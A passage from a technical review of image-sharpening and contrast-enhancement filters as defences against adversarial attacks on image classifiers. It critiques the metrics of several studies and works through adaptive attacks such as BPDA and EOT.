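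Sharpening helped adversarially trained models only slightly, partly because few attacks transferred to these models even without it. The attack success rate fell from 12.1% to 10.3%. Sharpening also helped against attacks computed on three source models at once, which usually transfer better than attacks computed on one.

The gains were smaller in two other tasks. In one, networks assign every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or pedestrian. With α = 0.25, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 35.9% to 37.8% under one attack and from 37.8% to 39.5% under another. In the other task, object detection, the average precision score rose from 21.5% to 26.0%. Liang and Pun attribute the smaller gains to weaker transfer by the attacks they used in these tasks.

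Websites often compress uploaded pictures, which might undo the sharpening. Liang and Pun therefore compressed the attacked images as JPEGs at quality settings of 40 and 70, and most of the benefit remained.

Sharpening reduced clean accuracy much less than CLAHE had in the scaphoid study. Across 18 classifiers that had not trained on sharpened images, average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.8% at α = 0.10 and to 93.4% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, the nine convolutional networks lost 2.6 points on average, while the nine transformers and related designs lost only 0.5. DenseNet-161, a convolutional network, lost four points, and a few of the transformers improved slightly. A defender who doesn't know which classifier will process the images would be safer with an α near 0.10.

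### Attackers who know about the sharpening

Liang and Pun test classifiers only against transfer attacks, which don't use the target's own gradient. Results from a different method suggest that this matters. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, also alter images before release, using the gradients of an adversarially trained network. Against attackers with full access to the target classifier, their method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%. But that classifier was adversarially trained too, and they warn that protecting images in advance does not work for ordinary, non-robust classifiers. Liang and Pun's gains on ordinary classifiers don't contradict this, because their attackers had to craft their attacks on another model.

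Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows their method and tries to remove the protection by reconstructing the original image before attacking it. Starting the method from a random point made the reconstruction difficult. In one CIFAR-10 test, about 80% of the reconstructions were near the maximum permitted distance from the original, which left little room for a perturbation. Most of the resulting attacks exceeded the limit, and these counted as successes for the defender.

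Wang and colleagues found a more effective reversal, in which the attacker applies the protection a second time and subtracts the resulting change from the protected image. When the attacker had full access to the protective network, this reduced accuracy under attack from 86.3% to 76.2%, only 2.2 points above the level without protection. A similar reversal reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 73.6% for an older method that, like Moon and colleagues', uses a two-level search. Attackers without the protective network's weights had little success, so Wang and colleagues recommend keeping that network private.

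Laplacian sharpening uses no private network or random starting point, and its gain is at least 1 at every frequency, so an attacker who knows α can divide each frequency component by its gain and recover nearly the whole original. At α = 0.10, sharpening raises the contrast of one-pixel stripes from 10 grey levels to 22, and dividing by 2.2 restores it to 10. The division also shrinks any rounding errors at that frequency. The original values are lost only where the software clipped pixels to black or white. An attacker who doesn't know α could try a few plausible values and check which one removes the halos around strong edges.

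Whether this breaks the defence depends on which image the budget is measured from. In the line example, undoing the sharpening darkens the line by 12 grey levels, and the attack then darkens it by eight more. The total of 20 exceeds a budget of eight measured from the sharpened image, but the result is within eight levels of the original. A person who sees only the final picture would have no reason to suspect it. A test of this placement should therefore report accuracy against an attacker who removes the sharpening first, with the budget measured from the original.

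The attacker doesn't need to reverse the filter if the unsharpened picture is available elsewhere, such as on another website or in a backup. A defender who sharpens stored images should check whether the classifier's software sharpens them again. Two passes at α = 0.10 amplify one-pixel stripes by a factor of 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84, which is more than a single pass at 0.25. The second pass also amplifies anything the attacker added between the two.

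## Reading the accuracy recovery reported under FGSM and PGD

The chest X-ray study by Neha and colleagues covers CLAHE, unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis in one experiment, under both FGSM and PGD. They report that their method reduces the effect of attacks by up to 72.22% on one vision transformer and 86.58% on another. These percentages are not recovered accuracy.

### The chest X-ray experiment

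The classifiers label each chest X-ray as normal or pneumonia. Neha and colleagues trained them on 80% of the images and tested them on the other 20%. A U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image, first finds the lungs, and the software blanks out the rest. One of the three filters then enhances what remains. Each classifier trains on the output of one filter, and attacked images go through the same steps at test time. A second set of experiments leaves out the lung segmentation.

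The experiments used a convolutional network (CNN) with 12 convolutional layers and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/32. Their clean accuracies are 94%, 90% and 91%, but it isn't clear whether these were measured with a filter applied. The FGSM results below are for a budget of 0.001. PGD used a budget of 1/255, a "step size" of 2 and seven steps.

Each cell gives the "rate of reduction" in percent, first under FGSM and then under PGD. For the two sharpening filters, each figure is the best result among the settings tried, so the FGSM and PGD figures may come from different settings.

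| Filter | Lungs segmented | CNN | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAHE | No | 82.75 / 73.44 | 28.46 / 4.23 | 2.81 / 13.82 |
| CLAHE | Yes | 72.08 / 50.11 | 42.67 / 6.67 | 9.87 / 11.90 |
| Unsharp masking | No | 77.24 / 75.96 | 72.22 / 22.21 | 48.39 / 17.30 |
| Unsharp masking | Yes | 84.70 / 82.79 | 67.74 / 36.25 | 86.58 / 79.57 |
| High-frequency emphasis | No | 42.04 / 57.74 | 43.42 / 19.07 | 42.52 / 48.26 |
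| High-frequency emphasis | Yes | 80.07 / 82.09 | 53.67 / 17.25 | 25.65 / 80.26 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | – | – | 9.97 / 13.24 | 17.49 / 2.83 |

CLAHE looks excellent on the CNN but nearly useless on ViT-L/32 under FGSM. Without segmentation, CLAHE beats JPEG compression in two of the four comparisons on the transformers and loses the other two. Neha and colleagues also tried cropping two pixels from each side of the image and rescaling it, but test accuracy fell below 60%.

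A filter's results on one network may be a poor guide to its results on another. Mukta and colleagues also found this with a different filter, which cut the number of brightness levels to 16. Its defence success rate was 52.23% on ResNet50, 16.30% on MobileNetV2 and 0.20% on EfficientNetB0.

### What the rate of reduction measures

The rate compares how far an attack shifts the predicted probabilities with and without the added steps:

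rate of reduction = (shift without them − shift with them) ÷ shift without them

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.95 to 0.35 on the original network and from 0.58 to 0.475 on the network with the filter. The shifts are 0.60 and 0.105, so the rate of reduction is 82.5%. But both networks misclassify the attacked image, because the correct label's probability falls below 0.5 in each.

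The rate can also be low when the filter restores the correct label. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.47 without the filter but only to 0.55 with it, the label is correct again, yet the rate is only 17%. A useless network that output 0.5 for every image would score 100%. Neha and colleagues give no robust accuracy for any network, and readers cannot calculate it from these rates.

The printed algorithm has a more basic fault. It adds up the probabilities of class A over all test images, does the same for class B, and averages the two totals:

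P = (sum of p(A) + sum of p(B)) ÷ 2

If the two probabilities for each image sum to one, P is half the number of images, whatever the network predicts. For 100 images, P is 50 both before and after the attack. The shift is always zero, so the rate of reduction is zero divided by zero.

The CNN ends in a sigmoid function, which can produce two probabilities that don't sum to one, so the formula could return a number for this network. That number would only reflect changes in the sum, which has little to do with the label.

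In their text, Neha and colleagues describe averaging the probabilities of each class separately. This avoids the division by zero but can hide the effect of an attack. For example, a network might give pneumonia a probability of 0.1 on 50 normal X-rays and 0.9 on 50 pneumonia X-rays. An attack that swaps these values makes every prediction wrong, but the average probability of pneumonia stays at 0.5. Neha and colleagues may have instead averaged the change in the correct label's probability, which would be a sensible measure, but the published method doesn't describe that calculation.

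They also write that, for the original network, they first select the images on which the attack succeeded. The algorithm has no such step, and it isn't clear whether the selection applies to the filtered network too. If it doesn't, the comparison favours the filter. Suppose the attack shifts probabilities by 0.6 on the 40% of images where it succeeds and by 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.3. Comparing 0.6 with that average would give a 50% reduction even if the two networks were identical.

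Nine of the 216 recovery rates in the study's tables for the three filters are exactly 0, and none is negative. The filters are unlikely to have left accuracy exactly unchanged nine times, so the zeros probably stand for settings where filtering increased the attack's effect. Seven of the nine are among the 24 settings that tested the CNN under FGSM without segmentation. The tables don't show how much harm, if any, filtering did in those seven.

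### The effect of picking the best setting

For ViT-B/32, Neha and colleagues tried 24 filter settings, each with and without segmentation, which makes 48 results per attack. Their summary figures for this network are 72.22% under FGSM and 36.25% under PGD. The two come from different filters:

| Defence on ViT-B/32 | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-filter unsharp masking, amount 3, no segmentation | 72.22% | 5.53% |
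| Maximum-filter unsharp masking, amount 4, with segmentation | 33.38% | 36.25% |
| Average of all 48 settings | 36.5% | 11.9% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 9.97% | 13.24% |

A defender has to choose a filter before knowing the attack, so no single system achieves both summary figures. The comparison with JPEG is also uneven because it compares the best of 48 settings with a single JPEG quality. Under PGD, JPEG did better than 28 of the 48 settings.

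The highest of many results is also likely to be high partly by chance. The 48 FGSM rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points. If all the settings were equally good and their rates varied this much by chance alone, the highest would still be about 73% on average. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the filters, but separating these from chance would take several training runs per setting.

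Some of the scatter is hard to explain any other way. On the CNN under FGSM, without segmentation, Gaussian unsharp masking with an amount of 3 has a rate of 44.70% at radius 5, 0% at radius 6 and 10.89% at radius 7. All three blurs are wide enough that each setting amplifies one-pixel detail about fourfold, so a real effect of the filter should not disappear at radius 6 and return at radius 7.

This problem affects the ViT-L/32 results less. Neha and colleagues tested only one setting per type of filter on that network, and nine of the ten sharpening settings were the ones that had done best on ViT-B/32 under FGSM, so ViT-L/32 is roughly a fresh test of settings chosen elsewhere. The minimum-filter setting that had reached 72.22% fell to 43.44% under FGSM and 12.35% under PGD, much as one would expect if luck had helped it the first time.

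Another setting held up better. Median-filter unsharp masking with an amount of 4, after segmentation, gave these rates:

| Network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.31% | 75.77% |
| ViT-B/32 | 66.57% | 34.74% |
| ViT-L/32 | 86.58% | 79.30% |

This is the part of the study most worth repeating with proper accuracy measurements. Gaussian unsharp masking with a radius of 5 and the same amount did about as well, but one of its results is doubtful because the CNN's PGD rows for amounts 3 and 4 at that radius are identical in both columns, which looks like a copying error.

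Both of these settings include segmentation, so the filter may not account for all of the recovery. Across the nine Gaussian settings on the CNN, segmentation raised the average FGSM rate from 23.8% to 71.8%. Segmentation blanks out everything except the lungs, which removes any perturbation elsewhere in the image. But in Niu and colleagues' experiment on photographs, erasing 80% of an FGSM perturbation restored little accuracy, which suggests that this alone may not achieve much. Segmentation also did little for CLAHE on ViT-L/32, where the FGSM rate rose only from 2.81% to 9.87%. The study has no result for segmentation without a filter, which would have been the obvious way to separate the two effects.

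### Budgets smaller than one grey level

On a 0–1 scale, the FGSM budget of 0.001 is 0.001 × 255 = 0.255 grey levels. If the original pixels were whole grey levels, rounding the attacked image to 8 bits would erase the perturbation before any filter acts, and the recovered accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the filter.

Neha and colleagues also tested budgets up to 0.005 on the CNN. Rounding would affect them as follows:

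| FGSM budget | Change in grey levels | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.765 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.275 | 1 |

The PGD budget of 1/255 is exactly one grey level, so a change of that size survives. This could help explain why the rates on ViT-B/32 are so much lower under PGD than under FGSM. The PGD budget was also almost four times the FGSM budget, so the difference between the two columns doesn't show how well the filters work against an iterative attack.

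It is unclear from the study whether rounding happened, and the evidence is mixed. OpenCV's CLAHE accepts only whole numbers, so a pipeline that used it would have had to convert the pixel values first. But if rounding had completely erased the perturbation, the shift would have been zero and the rate close to 100%, whereas the rate for CLAHE on ViT-L/32 was 2.81%.

Resizing could account for this. It usually leaves pixels at fractional grey levels, so rounding no longer erases the attack. An increase of 0.255 pushes about one pixel in four over a rounding boundary, raising it by a whole level, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is still about 0.255, so in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model the attack would shift the weighted sum by about as much as before.

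The results at the larger budgets could help settle this. If the original pixels were whole grey levels and the software rounded them after the attack, the attacked images would be the same at every budget from 0.002 to 0.005. The rate should then change sharply between 0.001 and 0.002 and stay flat afterwards. Neha and colleagues contradict themselves about the trend. They write that the rate decreases as ε decreases, but then explain why larger values are harder to counter.

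They defend the small budgets by arguing that an attacker would avoid larger ones because people could see the changes. That is a weak reason to stop at 0.005, which is only 1.3 grey levels, when tests on photographs commonly allow eight.

Other researchers noticed the rounding problem years earlier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels, but matters for attacks with much smaller changes. Its success rates therefore count only images that still fool the network after rounding. Where rounding weakens an attack, a search that changes one pixel at a time can restore it. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) surveyed attack methods and found 29 affected by the problem. Of the 14 affected tools it examined, ten had no way to avoid or reduce it.

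### Spotting dropped fractions in published figures

Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding creates a different error, and a published figure can sometimes reveal it. Mukta and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of their attacked images, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, in which a higher value means a smaller change. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared change)

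Their smallest perturbation budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.13 grey levels. Changing every pixel value by that amount would give a PSNR of 66 dB. They report 51.16 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared change of about 0.5, as if half the pixel values had dropped by one grey level and the other half had not changed. Dropping the fractional part of each pixel value has exactly this effect, because darkened values fall by a whole level and brightened ones return to their original value.

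The larger budgets fit the same explanation. The calculated columns assume that the software dropped the fractions, and that MobileNetV2's pixels ran from −1 to 1 but ResNet50's from 0 to 1:

| Budget | MobileNetV2, reported | MobileNetV2, calculated | ResNet50, reported | ResNet50, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.16 | 51.14 | 51.16 | 51.14 |
| 0.01 | 44.18 | 44.15 | 40.04 | 40.00 |
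| 0.05 | 31.91 | 31.85 | 26.28 | 26.19 |
| 0.1 | 26.28 | 26.19 | 20.19 | 20.00 |

The match is close enough to suggest that ResNet50 received perturbations about twice as large as MobileNetV2's at the same nominal budget, although Mukta and colleagues describe a single scale for all their images. The software may have dropped the fractions only when calculating the PSNR, in which case the classifiers received the intended perturbations. Either way, ResNet50 recovered more than MobileNetV2 did at the smallest budget, so the mismatch doesn't explain its advantage.

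PSNR is useful for this kind of check but not for choosing a filter, because a filter that makes attacked images look closer to the originals doesn't necessarily help the classifier. Mukta and colleagues found no significant correlation between the PSNR of the filtered images and the share of labels recovered, on either network.

### What the attacks were aimed at

Neha and colleagues call both FGSM and PGD white-box attacks. Their algorithm attacks the unfiltered test image, and the system then segments and filters the result. The algorithm doesn't specify which network supplied the gradient, and at least three are possible.

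If the gradient came from the original network, the attack on the retrained one was only a transfer attack. If it came from the retrained classifier without the filter, the classifier was processing images unlike its training data, and its gradient might have been a poor approximation of the complete system's. The strictest test would use the gradient of the U-Net, filter and classifier together. Neha and colleagues probably didn't run this test, because common versions of CLAHE and the U-Net's mask don't provide a usable gradient without a substitute, and they don't mention using one.

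The PGD settings are also odd. A "step size" of 2 must mean at least two grey levels, whichever scale it refers to, but the budget is one grey level either side of the original. A single step can therefore move a pixel across its whole permitted range. Projection keeps the pixel within that range, so after every step a pixel with a nonzero gradient is one grey level above or below its original value, unless it reaches black or white first. The attack recomputes the gradient seven times, but it can't make the small corrections that usually give PGD its advantage over FGSM.

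Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of eight grey levels. Neha and colleagues may have kept the same number and size of steps while reducing the budget. A smaller step would probably have made the attack stronger, so their PGD rates may overstate how well the filters work.

### Studies that report accuracy under attack

Sitawarin and colleagues tested a defence that applies a random selection of image transformations, in random order, to each picture. The selection is drawn from about 26 transformations, including ordinary and adaptive histogram equalization. They trained a classifier with these transformations on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, and attacked it using 40-step PGD with a budget of 16 grey levels.

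Clean accuracy was 88.10%. Accuracy under attack was 52.32% when the attack estimated the gradients of most transformations using small neural networks trained to imitate them, and 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever these existed. The defence was the same in both cases, so more than half of its apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the first attack. This result can't isolate the effect of equalization, because the other transformations were active too.

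Liang and Pun report that Laplacian sharpening lowered the success rate by 14.7% for attacks computed on several models at once. But they sharpened the images before the attack, so this figure doesn't apply to a filter used at test time.

In *HERMES*, Fasulo, Babboni and Omelchenko (2025) tested smoothing filters and JPEG compression on a network that looks for cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. They state explicitly that the attacker knows the network but not the filter, and they give results on clean and attacked images side by side.

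The measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the attack has almost completely reversed the ranking.

| Filter | Clean | PGD, 2.6 grey levels | PGD, 26 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.001 |
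| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.925 | 0.732 | 0.002 |
| Median filter | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.221 |
| Total variation minimization | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.505 |

At the smaller budget, JPEG compression recovers most of the lost performance and only slightly reduces performance on clean images. At the larger budget, the same setting recovers none of it. Total variation minimization, which smooths an image while trying to keep its strong edges, does best there. Fasulo and colleagues call its score of 0.505 non-trivial, but random guessing would score about the same.

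Under FGSM, many of the filters seemed to work better as the budget grew. Fasulo and colleagues explain that FGSM with a large budget leaves coarse noise that smoothing easily removes. The pattern disappeared under PGD, so a study that tested only one large FGSM budget would have reached the wrong conclusion.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) checks whether a gain in accuracy under PGD depends on the attack's random starting point. On handwritten digits attacked with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.15 (38 grey levels), reducing the number of brightness levels raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. Repeating the attack from five random starting points changed the undefended accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and the gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 points each time, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain the improvement. More than half the digits were still misclassified, and the repeats don't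 cover differences between training runs.

The number of test images also limits precision. Mukta and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 47.7% to 56.7% for their best result, measured on about 500 images. With so few images, a difference of two or three percentage points between filters may be due to chance.

Clean accuracy should be compared separately, even when the classifier was trained on filtered images. *GC-ART* (2026), a study of methods for correcting brightness and contrast, applied histogram equalization and CLAHE during both training and testing, but didn't test adversarial attacks. Histogram equalization worked very well on images with artificially low contrast, keeping 87.14% accuracy at the most severe level. On undamaged images, it was about 2.4 points less accurate than the learned methods. CLAHE did worse than histogram equalization on every measure.

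### What a usable result must state

- Clean accuracy and robust accuracy, each with and without the filter, on the same test images, along with the number of images.
- The budget in grey levels, and whether the attacked images were converted to 8 bits before filtering. If they were, robust accuracy after the conversion alone.
- The network that supplied the gradients, and whether the attack included the filter and any other preprocessing.
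- The number of attack steps, their size and the number of random starts.
- One filter setting for all attacks, which the researchers chose using other images.
- Separate results for any segmentation or retraining that accompanies the filter.
- The spread of results over several training runs, if the classifier was retrained.

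## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

When an adaptive attacker follows the gradient of the filter and classifier together, the filter usually recovers less accuracy than it first seemed to. It can even make the system easier to fool than the classifier alone.

### A four-pixel example

This example uses a greyscale image of four pixels arranged in a ring, so that each pixel has two neighbours. Its values are x = (1, −0.5, 1, 0), where zero means mid-grey. A linear classifier with weights w = (4, 1, 4, −1) returns one label if the weighted sum is positive and another if it is negative. The weighted sum for this image is 4 − 0.5 + 4 − 0 = 7.5.

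FGSM moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)ε = 10ε. The label flips at ε = 0.75.

The defender now adds the sharpening filter [−1, 3, −1], which triples each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. The sharpened image is (3.5, −3.5, 3.5, −2), and its score is 26.5. The filter turns the old perturbation, (−ε, −ε, −ε, +ε), into (−3ε, −ε, −3ε, +5ε), which lowers the score by 30ε. The label now flips at ε = 26.5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.883, so the filter seems to have made the classifier 18% harder to fool.

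An attacker who knows about the filter first works out how each original pixel affects the final score. Brightening the second pixel by one unit raises its filtered value by 3, which adds 3 to the score because its weight is 1. It also lowers each neighbour's filtered value by one unit, and both neighbours have a weight of 4, so the total effect is 3 − 8 = −5. Repeating this calculation for all four pixels gives effective weights of (12, −5, 12, −11), whose absolute values add up to 40.

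| Attack | Score of the clean image | Drop in score | Budget that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7.5 | 10ε | 0.75 |
| Filter on, old perturbation | 26.5 | 30ε | 0.883 |
| Filter on, attack includes it | 26.5 | 40ε | 0.6625 |

The last two attacks differ only at the second pixel, which the old attack darkens and the new one brightens, and this difference turns an apparent gain into a loss.

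Sharpening can also make a classifier harder to attack. With weights of (3, 1, 3, 1) and the image (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the adaptive attacker needs a budget of 0.25 without the filter and 0.5 with it, because the image's contrast lies in a fine pattern that this classifier had underweighted. Finding out which case a real network resembles requires testing it.

### Finding a gradient for each filter

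Gaussian unsharp masking is linear, so an attacker can find its gradient exactly and with little computation. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the sharpened image and sharpens that gradient with the same radius and amount. In the example, this turned (4, 1, 4, −1) into (12, −5, 12, −11). For high-frequency emphasis, the attacker multiplies the gradient's Fourier transform by the same gains that the filter applies to the image. The median, maximum and minimum versions of unsharp masking also have usable gradients, since each output depends on the pixel the filter selected from the window.

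Clipping and rounding can block the gradients that PGD relies on. A pixel that sharpening has pushed past black or white has a gradient of zero, so PGD doesn't change it, even if a larger change would bring it back into range. Rounding to whole grey levels gives a zero gradient nearly everywhere. The usual remedy is to clip and round when computing the label but ignore both steps when computing the gradient.

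CLAHE and plain histogram equalization look up each pixel's new brightness in a table, which has no gradient. An attacker can instead freeze the current table, join its entries into a smooth curve and use the curve's slope. On a greyscale image, including the slope makes little difference to FGSM or PGD, because they use only the gradient's sign and the slope is positive at every brightness level in the tile. The attacker can get the same steps by taking the classifier's gradient at the equalized image and applying it directly to the original pixels.

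If the attacker holds the equalization table fixed, the gradient omits the attack's effect on the table. To include that effect, the attacker can count each pixel partly towards several neighbouring histogram bins, so that the table changes smoothly. According to Kornia's *Equalization and histograms*, the library's differentiable option for CLAHE, "slow_and_differentiable", is off by default. A researcher who leaves it off may get no useful gradient and mistake that for robustness.

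### BPDA, for filters without a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the general method its name, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write f for the real filter, s for a smooth substitute that behaves similarly, and C for the classifier. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Pass the current attacked image x through the real filter to get f(x).
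2. Classify f(x) and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image f(x).
4. Carry that gradient back to the original pixels using the derivative of s instead of f.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step, return any pixel that has left the budget, and start again from the new image.

The simplest substitute is s(x) = x, which treats the filter as doing nothing. The attacker then skips the fourth step and applies the gradient at f(x) directly to x, whereas a non-adaptive attack takes the gradient at the unfiltered image. Athalye and colleagues argue that the substitution works when the filter changes the image only slightly, as JPEG compression does.

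Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) must keep the real filter in the forward pass and use a differentiable substitute only in the backward pass. Using the substitute in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each gradient is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out.

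Enhancement filters can change an image a lot, which makes the do-nothing substitute less reliable. It fails in the four-pixel example. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker who ignores the filter's derivative gets the old perturbation again and needs a budget of 0.883. More steps or random starts wouldn't help, because every gradient has the wrong sign at the second pixel.

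A better substitute doesn't have to match the filter exactly. If the attacker guesses the kernel [−a, 1 + 2a, −a], the second pixel's effective weight is 1 − 6a. The real filter has a = 1, but any guess above 1/6 gives the right sign at all four pixels and therefore the strongest attack. An attacker who knows that the defender sharpens, but not by how much, may lose very little attack strength.

### EOT, for filters with random settings

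Some defenders draw the filter's settings at random for each image, for example by leaving Albumentations' CLAHE at its default range of clip limits. One gradient then describes only one draw, and the next image may pass through a different filter. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

gradient ≈ (1 ÷ n) × [ ∇ₓ L(C(f₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓ L(C(fₙ(x)), y) ]

At each PGD step, the attacker draws n new random filter settings, computes a gradient for each, and moves the pixels using the average. If the filter also lacks a gradient, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate one for each setting.

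Suppose the defender in the four-pixel example sharpens half the time and averages the scores over many draws. The clean image then scores (7.5 + 26.5) ÷ 2 = 17. The old perturbation lowers the average by 20ε and flips the label at ε = 0.85. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (8, −2, 8, −6), so an EOT attack lowers the score by 24ε and succeeds at ε = 0.708. This is still below the undefended classifier's threshold of 0.75.

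### How adaptive attacks broke earlier preprocessing defences

Guo and colleagues showed how effective preprocessing can look when the attacker doesn't know about it. They tested five transformations on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The transformations were cropping and enlarging, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, total variation minimization, and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The attacker had the classifier's weights but not the transformation. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, compared with an expected maximum of 76%. Total variation minimization and quilting gave the right label for 30–40%.

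The best defence in "Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" stopped 90% of attacks when the classifier was also trained on transformed images. But the perturbations were computed on a network trained on ordinary images, so this was only a transfer attack. The paper attributes the strength of total variation minimization and quilting to their randomness and lack of a gradient.

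EOT and BPDA deal with those two obstacles. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the do-nothing substitute against JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels, and both methods together against the other two. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong label every time. The perturbations were tiny, typically 0.005 per pixel value, or about 1.3 grey levels, according to the summary of results. The paper's main text gives 0.05, but this looks like a slip, since the perturbation was only 1% as large as the image by Guo and colleagues' measure.

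The same re-evaluation covered nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. One of the six resizes and pads each image at random. The original paper reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and described an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% while changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

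*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) repeated the test on six defences that only preprocess the image. After 50 rounds of BPDA, five of them had less than 5% accuracy. The paper's own random transformations resisted BPDA well, which it attributes to how much they alter the image, since BPDA assumes that the filter barely changes it. Strong sharpening would also violate that assumption, but this isn't evidence that it is a good defence, because an attacker can use the filter's exact derivative instead of BPDA's approximation.

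Researchers quickly adopted adaptive testing, but it is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

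"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" recommends starting with plain gradient descent on the complete system, including preprocessing, and adding complications only if that fails. Attacking the whole defence, or something close to it, helped break seven of the thirteen defences studied. The paper also concludes that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for the specific defence, so adding BPDA to a test doesn't guarantee a meaningful result.

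### BaRT and the cost of a poor substitute

The clearest measurements of what a poor substitute can hide come from BaRT, the random defence that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked, whose transformations include CLAHE and ordinary histogram equalization. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They accepted that single transformations are weak and combined many of them.

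NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that each of its 25 transformations, used alone, could be defeated every time. With ten applied at once, the classifier correctly labelled 65% of clean ImageNet photographs and 36% of attacked ones. The paper claims a 24-fold improvement because an adversarially trained network had labelled 1.5% correctly under attack. The attack used both BPDA and EOT, with up to 40 draws per step. The full set of experiments took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX server.

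The substitute in those attacks was a small imitation network for each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues compared these networks with the alternatives on their own rebuilt version of BaRT, at a budget of 16 grey levels:

| Gradient used by the attacker | Full BaRT | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
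| Do-nothing substitute | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The right-hand column isolates the effect of the substitute, because every transformation there has an exact gradient. The same classifier seemed to withstand the attack on 65% or 26% of images, depending on how the attacker computed the gradient. Attacks that used the elaborate imitation networks were less effective than attacks that ignored the transformations.

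Sitawarin and colleagues offer several explanations. An imitation network can compute each output pixel only from input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels further. It was trained on unaltered images, but during the attack it received images that other transformations had already changed. Finally, when the attacker passes a gradient back through ten transformations in a row, one bad approximation can make the final gradient inaccurate.

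The imitation network's short reach would also make it worse at imitating CLAHE. On a 224 × 224 image with an 8 × 8 grid, each output pixel depends on a region 56 pixels wide, most of which would be outside the network's reach. Even the strongest attack on full BaRT used these networks for both kinds of equalization, so the 25.24% figure may be too high.

A wrong gradient usually makes a defence look stronger than it is. PGD does not check whether the gradient is correct, so it follows it, stays within the budget, and returns an image that the classifier still labels correctly, which is also what happens with a robust classifier. For this reason, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defences only from transformations with exact gradients. By that standard, Gaussian unsharp masking is a better candidate than CLAHE, since a defender can measure its weaknesses more reliably.

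### A tuned defence that included sharpening

Exact gradients were not enough either. Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest random defence they could, using an automated search to choose the strength or frequency of each transformation. The final version had 18 types of transformation, including sharpening, two edge filters and three kinds of blur. It applied up to 14 of them at a time and averaged the classifier's output over 20 random draws.

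Clean accuracy was 89.04%. A standard EOT attack with exact gradients reduced it only to 70.79%, which many papers would have reported as a success, but a better attack on the same system reduced it to 6.34%. Accuracy was still 85.46% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, even when combined with EOT. AutoAttack was designed for defences without randomness and stops as soon as an image fools the classifier once, which may happen by luck when the defence is random.

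The better attack differed in how it handled noise. Gradients from different random draws disagreed so much that ten of them gave an unreliable average. Four changes helped:

- It used the same order of transformations for all the draws within a step. Making this change to the standard attack was enough to lower accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%.
- It averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws first and then computed a simple loss, the best wrong label's score minus the correct label's.
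- It gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers.
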